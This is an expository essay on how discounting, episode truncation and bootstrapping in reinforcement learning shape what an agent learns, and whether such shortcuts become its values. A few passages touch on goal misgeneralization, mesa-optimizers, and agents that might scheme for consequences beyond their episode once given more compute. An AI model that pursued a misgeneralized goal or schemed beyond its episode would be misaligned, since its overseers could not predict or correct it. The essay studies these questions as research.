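# When Computational Shortcuts in Training Become an Agent's Values

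## Shortcuts, objectives and values

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Training then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Often the real problem is too long, noisy or expensive to learn from directly, so engineers alter it. They give less weight to distant rewards, stop each attempt after a fixed number of steps, or cap the size of any single reward. Such a change is a tractability shortcut. It is meant to help the agent learn, and the engineer usually doesn't want the finished agent to care about it, though the agent may come to care about it anyway.

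Suppose an agent can take 1 unit of reward now or wait five steps and collect 2 units. Its engineers train it with a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.8, the later reward counts for 2 × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.66, which is less than 1, so the agent learns to take the single unit. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 2 × 0.99^5 ≈ 1.90, so the agent learns to wait. The learned choice changes near γ = 0.87, where five steps of delay halve a reward's weight.

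The γ = 0.8 agent's choice is consistent with two different claims about it: that it does not care about later reward, and that its engineers only trained it as if it did not care.

### The basic vocabulary

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation; in current systems it is usually a neural network. An episode is one bounded attempt at the task. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (Kwiatkowski, Alvarado et al., 2022) describes it as running from an initial state until the agent reaches a terminal state or another condition, such as a time limit, ends it. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over the episode, Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. When γ = 1, the return is the total reward.

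Kwiatkowski and colleagues list the discount factor, γ, as an optional part of the problem's definition. This suggests an ambiguity in the field, where some researchers treat discounting as part of the task and others treat it as a setting of the learner. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that a policy is optimal only relative to some γ. If the same algorithm produces two policies when run with two discount factors, it is not clear which policy is better.

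A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This value is called the effective horizon, the number of steps beyond which rewards count for little. It is 5 steps at γ = 0.8 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. Horizon truncation instead gives no weight to rewards after the last step.

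Raising the discount factor γ does not always favour the same option, so γ is not simply a measure of patience. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in sequence. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at γ = 0.5 and is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1, so the agent takes that branch for intermediate values of γ and avoids it for very low and very high ones.

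Bootstrapping means using an estimate of future value in place of observed reward. An agent that had to finish a long episode before learning anything would learn slowly. Many algorithms therefore keep a running estimate of the return from each state. After a single step, they update that estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state.

Bootstrapping also affects what an agent learns from an episode that is cut short. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library for training environments and distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination means that the task itself is over, so the algorithm sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. Truncation means that time ran out, so the algorithm estimates the value of what would have followed. The paper's example is a race with a fixed number of laps.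 If the finish line counts as termination, the agent loses nothing by driving in a way that would crash the car just beyond it. If it counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued. It then earns somewhat less reward within the race but drives more safely near the end. Short episodes therefore need not teach short-sightedness, because even with identical laps, what the agent learns can depend on how the algorithm treats the cutoff.

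### Why engineers discount and truncate

One reason to discount is mathematical convenience. An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and two infinite returns cannot be ranked. With a discount factor γ below 1 and rewards of bounded size, every return is finite. Discounting also helps value estimates converge. In problems small enough to store every state's value in a table, each full round of bootstrapped updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge, with a faster guaranteed rate when γ is lower. This guarantee does not hold at γ = 1 or, in general, for neural networks, where the case for discounting is more empirical.

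Noise is another reason. A return that sums many uncertain rewards varies a lot from one attempt to the next. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) gives a bound for agents whose value the designer estimates by averaging M trial runs: the variance of the estimate is at most R²/((1−γ)²M), where R is the largest possible reward. Going from γ = 0.8 to γ = 0.99 raises the bound 400-fold, so the same guarantee takes 400 times as many runs. The actual noise may grow more slowly, since this is only an upper limit, but the direction is clear enough. For the choice between 1 unit now and 2 units later, patience has a price:

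| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of 2 units after 5 steps | Higher-valued choice | Variance bound for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | take 1 now | 4R² |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.66 | take 1 now | 25R² |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.18 | wait | 100R² |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.90 | wait | 10,000R² |

A step limit also caps the computation each attempt can use. Theory often assumes that an agent can act forever, but, as Towers and colleagues remark, researchers have finite time.

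These benefits can be large enough that discounting improves results even on an undiscounted objective. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) reports that when the goal was undiscounted total reward, on tasks of up to 2,000 steps, training with lower discount factors raised that total on every task. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) reports a similar result for algorithms that learn both a policy and a value estimate. The best results on an undiscounted objective came from discounting in the value estimate, partly because this lowered variance and partly, the experiments suggest, because it changed what the network had to represent. An engineer who cares equally about reward at every step can therefore have good reason to train with γ below 1, so the choice of γ is weak evidence about what the engineer wants.

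Other shortcuts can also change an agent's objective. Castro notes that researchers commonly clip every reward in the standard set of Atari video games to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings work across games. A reward of 1,000 then counts the same as a reward of 1. Some researchers also end the episode whenever the player loses a life, which can change performance a great deal. Two popular software libraries do this by default and two others do not, so the objective an agent trains on may depend on which library its engineer uses.

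Language models are a partial exception. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives γ = 1 as the setting for them, on the grounds that all tokens (the word fragments a model produces) in a single reply matter equally. If such a model turns out short-sighted, the point at which its training episodes end is a more likely cause than the discount factor. Some researchers do discount on purpose. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a γ below 1 to get shorter chains of reasoning, and lowers it as far as accuracy on the training problems allows. This discount is hardly a shortcut, because the designers want the brevity it produces.

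### Two objectives and an agent

The training objective is the quantity the learning procedure is built to increase, including any shortcuts. The evaluation objective is the quantity the designer cares about and measures at the end. The two routinely differ. Atari researchers train with discounting but report undiscounted scores, and Castro recommends that papers state both a training γ and an evaluation γ. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) reports that in many simulated robot-control tasks, the usual γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, while the evaluation runs for 1,000.

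Engineers can write both of these objectives down. What the trained agent pursues is distinct from both, and researchers have to infer it from the agent's behaviour or the network's internals.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against inferring an agent's values from its reward. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red things and getting reward, so it does not single out an agent that wants reward as such. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that mostly want other things. Turner limits the argument to common policy-training methods and allows that agents may acquire weaker, secondary values around reward. The argument seems right as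 far as it goes, but it mainly rules out inferring "the agent wants X" from "training selected for X" and does not establish what the agent wants instead.

The gap has some experimental support. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that stayed competent in unfamiliar settings but pursued the wrong goal. One could still solve its game levels but did not pursue the intended goal of collecting the coin. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve an objective. It calls that objective the mesa-objective, which may differ from the training objective.

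The gap is, if anything, wider for a discount factor than for a reward. An agent does not ordinarily observe γ, which appears only in the formula that determines how strongly each action is reinforced. Several different policies would satisfy that formula in the choice between 1 unit and 2. One takes the closest reward. Another adds up future rewards internally, shrinking them by a fifth at each step. A third weights all rewards equally but has very poor estimates of anything five steps away. Internalization is the process by which a feature of the training objective, such as a discount factor of 0.8, becomes something the agent wants for its own sake. The agent's choice of the single unit does not establish that this has happened.

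### Preference, belief and ability

A terminal preference is for something wanted for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something wanted as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them but believe they are good for her health. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

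Confusing the two can lead to very bad results. Marklund and colleagues construct a small world with a resting place that gives no reward, a stepping stone that gives a reward of −1 per step, and a goal that gives a large reward M but sends the agent back to the resting place for a long time. Suppose a flawed reward function instead gives M/20 for standing on the stepping stone. If M is large and the rest is long enough, the best policy under that function is to stay on the stone forever, which earns the lowest average true reward possible in that world. Marklund and colleagues study reward functions learned from people's choices, but the same ambiguity arises when people try to infer an agent's goals from its choices.

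It arises particularly for short-sighted behaviour. An agent may take 1 unit now instead of 2 units later for any of three reasons.

It may have a terminal preference for earlier reward. Such an agent can know that the 2 units will arrive, be able to wait for them, and still take the 1, because delay itself makes a reward worth less to it.

It may instead hold a belief about its situation, such as that time is running out. This agent wants as much reward as it can get, however late, but expects the episode to end before the 2 units arrive. If it thinks each step carries a 20% risk of ending the episode, it values the later reward at 2 × 0.8^5, the same 0.66 as before. Taking the single unit is then purely instrumental and rests on a belief that may be true or false.

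The agent may instead be limited in its ability. It would take the 2 units if it could work out that waiting leads to them, but it plans only three steps ahead, loses track of what it was waiting for, or has learned poor estimates of distant reward. A very simple policy that maps what it sees to an action, with no representation of later reward, is probably also a case of limited ability.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) draws a related distinction between capability failures, in which a model cannot pursue the intended goal, and goal misgeneralization, in which it has the necessary capabilities but its behaviour fits some other goal. The paper acknowledges that "capability" is hard to define for a neural network, and the same difficulty applies to the limits discussed here. The distinction also has no separate category for mistaken beliefs, although an agent that wrongly expects the episode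 to end may have both the right goal and the skill to pursue it. The three explanations can also overlap, since an agent could discount future rewards slightly, plan badly and be wrong about when the episode ends. Distinguishing them requires tests that change what the agent believes or can do while keeping the available rewards the same.

### More time, more compute, more freedom

The distinction matters most when the agent's circumstances change. Suppose engineers move the racing agent to a real track where nothing resets at the finish line, and it heads for a crash just past the line. If it believes that the race ends there, evidence that the track continues should change how it drives. If it cannot foresee the crash, a better predictive model or more computation for planning should help. But if it gives no weight to anything past the line, neither remedy will help, and better prediction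 may only make it cross the line faster and crash harder.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans with a learned model of the world, improving the model's predictions would probably reduce failures of competence but could worsen failures that come from a wrong goal, because the agent would pursue that goal more competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a capable agent with a wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, since it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

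An agent that gives no weight to consequences after its episode has little reason to scheme for them, but whether it stays indifferent depends on why it is indifferent. If the indifference is a terminal preference, it should survive extra planning time, at least until further training changes it. If it rests on a belief that nothing follows the episode, it may disappear when the agent learns that its actions have lasting effects. If the agent was merely unable to plan that far, it may disappear when someone gives the agent a longer run, a better memory or more compute. All of these agents could behave identically in short episodes, so a developer who tested them only there could not tell which kind of agent was about to get more time.

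## What a discounted or truncated training procedure optimizes

Training with a discount factor γ favours waiting five steps for 2 units of reward over taking 1 unit now if γ is above (1/2)^(1/5) ≈ 0.871. Training with γ = 0.88 and training with γ = 0.999 therefore favour the same policy, while γ = 0.86 favours a different one. For a reward r now and a larger reward R after k steps, the threshold is (r/R)^(1/k). It rises to about 0.986 if the 2 units arrive after 50 steps and about 0.9986 if they arrive after 500, so the common setting of 0.99 favours waiting 50 steps but not 500.

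Whether discounting changes the best policy depends on both the problem and γ. If one option gives at least as much reward as the other at every step, no discount factor can reverse their ranking. Otherwise the ranking may switch as γ changes, sometimes more than once.

### Blackwell optimality

In any problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy is best for every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved this in 1962, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. For a fixed policy, the values of the states satisfy v = r + γPv, where r lists the expected immediate reward in each state and P holds the probabilities of moving between states. Solving these linear equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so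 it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. We only need to compare policies that fix one action per state, and there are finitely many of those, so their rankings stop changing at some γ below 1.

A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik also define a Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In the choice between 1 unit and 2, this factor is 0.871.

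*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that below that threshold, the range of γ splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. For example, suppose the choice is between the branch worth 50γ − 50γ² from the previous section and 10 units immediately. The branch is best for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72, and the 10 units are best for lower or higher γ.

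Maximizing average reward per step instead would ignore rewards received in any finite period, because the average is taken over an endless future. Taking 1 unit once and taking 2 units once both average zero, so this criterion cannot rank one above the other. A Blackwell-optimal policy takes the 2 units. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal, but an average-optimal policy may not be Blackwell-optimal.

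Above the threshold, discounting can still break ties. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* analyses a language model that gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For γ near 1, the model's discounted return is approximately p(1 − (1−γ)(L−1)), where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. The best policy maximizes p first and, among equally accurate policies, minimizes L. With a lower γ, a shorter but less accurate policy can be best. Suppose one policy always succeeds, taking three or four steps with equal chance, and another takes two steps but succeeds only 90% of the time. The reliable policy has the higher discounted return when γ is above about 0.93, and the quick one does below that.

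### Why the threshold is hard to know or reach

*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives a simple case where it is difficult to pick a γ above the threshold. An agent can stay where it is and collect a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Staying has the higher discounted value exactly when ε > γ^H. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.955 for a walk of 100 steps and about 0.995 for a walk of 1,000.

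An engineer who knows the distance and both rewards can compute a safe γ. Denis shows that knowing only two of the three is not enough, because any γ the engineer picks will be too low for some problem consistent with those two facts. And the engineer may well be training an agent because nobody knows where the large rewards are.

Knowing the threshold does not solve the problem either, because the right and wrong policies have almost equal values just above it. Denis ran an algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, a policy whose value is within a chosen tolerance of the best. With γ less than 10^−10 above the threshold and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs returned the wrong policy after about 26 billion samples each. The two policies differed in value by about 0.0005, so the wrong one was well within the tolerance. With γ = 0.85, slightly further above the threshold, and a tolerance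 of 0.1, all five runs found the right policy after about 100 billion samples each. The algorithm's guarantee did not ensure that result, because the policies still differed in value by only about 0.0025.

The threshold can also be extremely close to 1 in small problems. Consider a problem with 21 states, adapted from a construction in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026). An agent can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or give up 3 units of reward to start a series of coin flips. Any tail sends it back to the start. Twenty heads in a row take it to a state that gives 1 unit at every step forever. An attempt succeeds with probability 2^−20, so starting is worthwhile only if the final state is worth more than about 3 × 2^20 units, which requires an effective horizon of about 3.1 million steps.

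Such horizons require a lot of computation. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the number of iterations a standard exact method needs grows roughly with 1/(1−γ), and that some methods that learn from samples scale with the cube of 1/(1−γ). An upper bound on the threshold would identify a safe γ, but *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) acknowledges that all of its bounds may be exponentially close to 1. These are worst cases, and many practical problems are probably much easier. Still, an engineer who doesn't know the problem cannot assume that γ = 0.99 gives the same best policy as values closer to 1.

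### Truncation, with and without a value estimate

Discounting determines how much later reward justifies giving up reward now. At γ = 0.8, giving up 1 unit now is worthwhile for anything above 1/0.8^5 ≈ 3.05 units after five steps. If training instead leaves out all reward from the fifth step on, no reward in that period, however large, justifies giving up 1 unit now.

Before the cutoff, however, truncation can favor delayed rewards more than discounting does. With a limit of 1,000 steps and no discounting, the best policy gives up 1 unit of reward now for 1.01 units after 900 steps. With γ = 0.99, the later reward would have to be at least about 8,500 units. Unlike discounting at a constant rate, a fixed limit also makes the best action depend on how many steps remain. An agent choosing between 1 unit now and 2 units in five steps should wait if it is early in the episode but take the 1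 unit if only three steps remain.

An algorithm can truncate its computation without truncating its objective. The discounted return equals

r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(n−1)r_(n−1) + γ^n V(s_n),

where V(s_n) is the discounted value of the state reached at step n. The algorithm can stop after n steps and put an estimate in place of V(s_n). With n = 1, this is the target r + γV(s′) used in the bootstrapped updates that the previous section described.

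Suppose γ = 0.99 and the computation stops after three steps. An agent waiting for the 2 units has received nothing by then, but it is two steps away from them, so its state is worth 2 × 0.99² ≈ 1.96. Discounting this by three more steps gives 1.90, the same as the full calculation. If the algorithm uses zero instead of an estimate of that state's value, waiting is worth nothing. If it uses an estimate that is half the correct value, waiting is worth 0.95 and the agent takes the single unit. This last choice looks impatient, but it comes from an error in the estimate, and the objective is unchanged.

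The algorithm has to learn the value estimate from data. In the racing example of Towers and colleagues, the laps are identical, so the algorithm can learn from early laps what would follow the finish line. If every training attempt stops at step three and nothing seen earlier resembles what comes next, it has no data from which to learn V(s_3). Bootstrapping at the cutoff then preserves the formal objective, but the agent might still behave as if nothing followed.

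A similar method can extend a discounted estimate to a longer horizon. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) expresses the value under a high discount factor γ′ as the value under a lower one, γ, plus a series of corrections. Each added term multiplies the bound on the remaining error by (γ′−γ)/(1−γ). When γ is 0.99 and γ′ is 0.999, this ratio is 0.9, so it takes 22 terms to shrink the bound about tenfold. Estimating each term from samples also adds noise. In a ten-state test, the error fell at first as Tang and colleagues added terms, then rose slightly.

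### A preference or a tool

Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that the discount factor γ sometimes represents a decision maker's preference for earlier reward and is sometimes only an algorithmic device. Under the first reading, we can ask whether a rational agent could have such a preference, and under the second, how the device affects learning.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives a form of discounting from seven axioms about an agent's preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state and a plan for acting from it. The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. They imply that a single numerical utility represents the agent's preferences. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between plans that differ only in actions it would never get to take. The sixth,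 dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank two continuations the same way before and after it takes the action that leads to them. The seventh requires that, as n grows, following a plan for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first plan forever.

From these axioms Pitis derives

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where Π is the plan after action a, and s′ is the next state. The multiplier Γ has the role of a discount factor, but it can vary with the state and the action. It can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms do not require it.

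Pitis uses an agent that walks forever along a cliff to show what a fixed γ leaves out. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. With one state per path and γ = 0.9, rewards that correctly describe the best policy give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1. This seems a good reason not to treat constant discounting as a requirement of rationality, although someone who rejects one of the axioms, such as dynamic consistency, need not accept Pitis's alternative either.

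Pitis also proves that, given the optimal policy under any utility that satisfies the axioms, and any γ below 1, there is a reward function that makes the same policy optimal with the same optimal values. This limits what behaviour can reveal about γ. Consider an agent with γ = 0.8 that takes 1 unit now over 2 units five steps later. An agent with γ = 0.99 would assign the same values to both options if each step of waiting also carried a penalty, rising from about 0.16 units on the first step to 0.38 on the fifth. Both agents would take the 1 unit, the first because it discounts steeply and the second because it dislikes waiting, though it hardly discounts.

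Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, address the second question. Regularization means adding a penalty to training so that a model fits the noise in its data less closely. They show that, for bootstrapped value estimates, lowering γ is equivalent to a particular penalty. Suppose the designer cares about a discount factor γ_e but trains with a lower γ. Each update changes the estimate V(s) in proportion to

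r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Multiplying this by γ_e/γ, and reducing the learning rate by the same factor to compensate, gives

(γ_e/γ)r + γ_e V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_e−γ)/γ)V(s).

The first three terms are an ordinary update at γ_e with rescaled rewards. The last term is what a penalty of λV(s)² would add, where λ = (γ_e−γ)/(2γ). It pulls every estimate towards zero. For γ_e = 0.99, λ is about 0.02 when γ = 0.95 and about 0.12 when γ = 0.8.

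Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated grid problems. A lower γ made the estimates more accurate when data were scarce, and a standard penalty on the model's parameters gave a similar benefit. The lower γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly, as expected from a penalty that applies only to states in the data.

Training at γ = 0.8 produces exactly the same sequence of parameters as training at γ = 0.99 with the penalty and the rescaling. So no one could tell from the resulting value network whether its engineer meant to express impatience or to control noise. The effect on behaviour can still be harmful, because an agent that acts on these estimates will take the single unit whatever the engineer intended.

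### The missing factor

So far the training objective has at least been clear: maximize the discounted return. Many widely used algorithms do not quite do that.

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that most increases an objective. For the discounted return, that direction is the expected value of

Σ γ^t · ψ(S_t, A_t) · Q_γ(S_t, A_t).

Here ψ is the change in θ that makes action A_t more likely in state S_t, and Q_γ is the expected discounted return from that point on. The inner discount, in Q_γ, reduces the weight of rewards that come long after a decision, while the outer factor, γ^t, reduces the weight of decisions that come late in the episode.

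In practice, engineers usually drop the outer factor. Tang and colleagues give the intuitive reason that it discounts later steps too heavily when the goal is total reward over a long run. With the factor in place and γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have less than 1% of the weight of the first one, so a robot would learn very little about the second half of a 1,000-step task. Raising γ to 0.999 would help in principle, but they report that it rarely works well.

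In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020, revised October 2026), Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. Their proof uses a task with two decisions. At the first, the agent continues with probability σ(θ1) and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. At the second, it collects a reward of 1 with probability σ(θ2) and otherwise gets nothing. The function σ(x) = 1/(1+e^−x) turns a parameter into a probability, and σ′ is its derivative.

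The undiscounted return is σ(θ1)σ(θ2), the probability of choosing correctly twice. Since the reward comes one step after the start, the discounted return is γσ(θ1)σ(θ2). Dropping γ^t leaves the update for the first decision unchanged, because γ^0 = 1, but removes a factor of γ from the update for the second:

| Update | Change in θ1 | Change in θ2 | Gradient of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted | γσ′(θ1)σ(θ2) | γσ(θ1)σ′(θ2) | γσ(θ1)σ(θ2) |
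| Outer γ^t dropped | γσ′(θ1)σ(θ2) | σ(θ1)σ′(θ2) | no function |
| Undiscounted | σ′(θ1)σ(θ2) | σ(θ1)σ′(θ2) | σ(θ1)σ(θ2) |

The shortened update uses the discounted objective for the first decision and the undiscounted objective for the second. If it were the gradient of some function, the derivative of its first component with respect to θ2 would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to θ1, because the order of differentiation would not matter. These derivatives are γσ′(θ1)σ′(θ2) and σ′(θ1)σ′(θ2), respectively. They differ by (1−γ)σ′(θ1)σ′(θ2), which is positive for every γ below 1 and all parameter values, so no function can have this update as its gradient, even in a small region.

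In this task the mismatch does no harm, since both components still push the agent towards the reward. Nota and Thomas therefore construct a second task, in which a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. They set γ = 0 for simplicity, so only immediate rewards count. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. In the second, action 1 gives −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 gives 2 but leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 is best by either objective, with a discounted return of 1 and an undiscounted return of 99.

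The shortened update counts only immediate rewards but gives both decisions full weight. The first state contributes 2p(1−p) and the second contributes −4p(1−p). The sum is negative, so p falls towards zero and the agent learns to always choose action 2. Its returns approach −1 and −99, the worst possible under both objectives. The failure comes from combining immediate-only rewards with full weight on both decisions. With the outer factor, the second decision would have had zero weight and the agent would have learned action 1. With no discounting, the later reward of 100 would have outweighed the loss of 2.

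The example is artificial, but neural networks also share parameters across states, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another. Nota and Thomas add that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

They also reviewed the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight algorithms omit an explicit outer discount factor, but only one paper mentioned this. Two made false claims about what their update was the gradient of, and a third overstated the case for interpreting its update as maximizing average reward. The revised version limits the mathematical result to updates summed over whole episodes that the current policy generated. The result does not directly cover algorithms that reuse old experience, or those, such as the widely used PPO, that optimize a substitute objective on each fixed batch of data.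 At γ = 1, as is usual for language models, the omission makes no difference.

### A biased route to total reward

The shortened update might still be a reasonable way to increase total reward, even if it does not increase the discounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) argues this, partly on the grounds that the discounted objective rarely reflects what practitioners want. The paper writes the shortened update as the undiscounted gradient minus an error, and shows that the size of the error is at most a constant times (1−γ). In the two-decision task, the error is zero for θ2 and (1−γ)σ′(θ1)σ(θ2) for θ1.

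Nota then proves that, despite this error, the undiscounted gradient goes to zero if γ rises towards 1 quickly enough compared with the shrinking learning rate. A learning rate of 1/i and γ = 1 − 1/i at update i would satisfy his conditions. In the limit, small changes to the parameters no longer improve total reward to first order, though the policy may not be the best one. The proof also assumes a smoothness property that, as Nota says, standard neural networks rarely satisfy.

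Engineers usually hold γ fixed, in which case the theorem does not apply. The error bound still applies, but its constant grows with the number of states and the length of the episode, so the bound may be too loose to be informative for a large task at γ = 0.99. The bound is also consistent with the worst-policy example, where γ was 0 and the error could be as large as the bound allows.

More recent work helps identify when the omission is safe. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) bounds the gap between the shortened update and the exact gradient, for both tasks with episodes and tasks that never end. The gap comes from a mismatch between how often the agent visits each state and how much weight discounting gives it, which vanishes as γ approaches 1. The paper's global convergence results are for tabular policies, which have separate parameters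 for each state, and may not hold for other policies. This fits the earlier examples, where the damage required a shared parameter. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well in practice and consider the reason an open question.

### What "learned γ" could mean

In one sense, an agent can literally learn γ. A value network trained with γ = 0.8 will, if training succeeds, assign about 0.66 to waiting for the 2 units. Some agents choose the option with the highest estimate, so these estimates directly determine what they do. In policy-gradient methods, however, the value network often serves only to train the policy, and engineers can discard it afterwards. The policy itself outputs action probabilities and need not represent a discount factor.

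A stronger claim is that the agent has internalized the discounted return as its goal. When training dropped the outer factor, this claim needs more care than it usually gets, because the procedure may not have been increasing the discounted return or any other fixed quantity. If it wasn't, training could still have produced an impatient agent, but we couldn't explain the impatience by saying that the agent wants what it was trained to maximize. We would need separate evidence that the agent is impatient.

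Behaviour can supply some of that evidence. If the agent values the rewards as its engineers do, taking the single unit shows at most that it acts as if γ were below 0.871, and waiting shows at most that it acts as if γ were above that. Varying the delay is more informative. An agent that discounts at 0.8 should give up 1 unit now for anything above 1.25 units after one step, 3.05 after five and 9.31 after ten. An agent that had only learned to take the nearest reward would take the 1 unit however large the later reward was.

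An agent that passed would still fit more than one description. By Pitis's theorem, it could have a higher γ and a dislike of waiting, although that dislike would have to grow in proportion to the size of the prize, which seems contrived. A less contrived possibility is that it does not discount but, like the agent in the previous section, sees a 20% risk of the episode ending at each step, which would produce exactly the same numbers.

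## How impatience can come from a value, a belief or a limit

Suppose three agents each choose between 1 unit of reward now and 2 units after a delay. The first discounts by γ = 0.99 as a preference. The second values early and late rewards equally but expects a 1% chance at every step that everything ends. The third also values them equally and expects no such ending, but it forecasts distant rewards badly. The first two agents wait if the delay is 68 steps or less and take the single unit if it is longer, because 2 × 0.99^69 is just under 1. The third can switch at nearly the same delay, although its choices are noisy.

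### A constant risk acts as a discount factor

The second agent survives each step with probability 0.99, so it survives the t steps needed to collect the reward r_t with probability 0.99^t. It receives nothing if it doesn't survive, so the reward's expected value is 0.99^t × r_t. Summing over all steps gives Σ 0.99^t r_t, the discounted return with γ = 0.99.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada et al., 2019) shows that, for every policy, state and action, the value with discount factor γ and no risk equals the undiscounted value with a constant probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. An agent that discounts and an agent that faces this risk therefore rank all policies the same way, and no choice of rewards and delays can distinguish them. The best policy is also the same, so engineers could aim for it either by discounting or by ending training episodes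 at random. The equivalence holds only if the risk is constant and the agent cannot affect it.

### An unknown risk gives a hyperbolic curve

The second agent might not know how large the risk is. Let λ be the hazard rate, so that the probability of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). A 1% risk per step corresponds to λ ≈ 0.01. In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens if the agent's uncertainty about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes small risks more likely than large ones. Averaging over all values of λ from 0 to infinity gives

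∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

Weighting rewards by 1/(1+kt) is called hyperbolic discounting. The curve falls more slowly at long delays than an exponential one, because an agent that has survived for a long time is probably in a world where the risk is low. With k = 0.01, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 9% of its weight, compared with 0.004% under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99. Other kinds of uncertainty give other curves, such as (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt) if λ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to k.

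Fedus and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where the agent makes one decision, which path to take. Path number a is a² steps long and ends in a reward of a. They trained agents without any risk, using various discount functions, and then compared the agents' value estimates with the true expected rewards when each episode carried a hidden risk with a mean hazard rate of 0.05. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 had a mean squared error of 0.002. The best single discount factor they report, 0.975, led to the right path but had an error of 0.566, so choosing the right path was weak evidence of which discount function an agent used. The hyperbolic agent's estimates fitted the risk closely even though it had trained without any. Its designers had built a belief about risk into its discount function, so the agent did not need to represent risk itself.

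A hyperbolic preference and a belief about an unknown risk can lead to different choices as time passes. Suppose k = 1/69 and an agent can have 1 unit at step 69 or 2 units at step 169. At the start these are worth 0.50 and 0.58, so it picks the later reward. At step 69 it may choose again. An agent with a hyperbolic preference that measures delay from the present now values the 2 units at 0.82, so it takes the 1 unit. An agent with an uncertain belief has learned from surviving that the risk is probably lower than it thought. Its average estimate of λ has halved, so it values the 2 units at 1.16 and keeps waiting. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), point out that Sozou's model predicts growing patience, whereas people often become less patient as a reward gets close.

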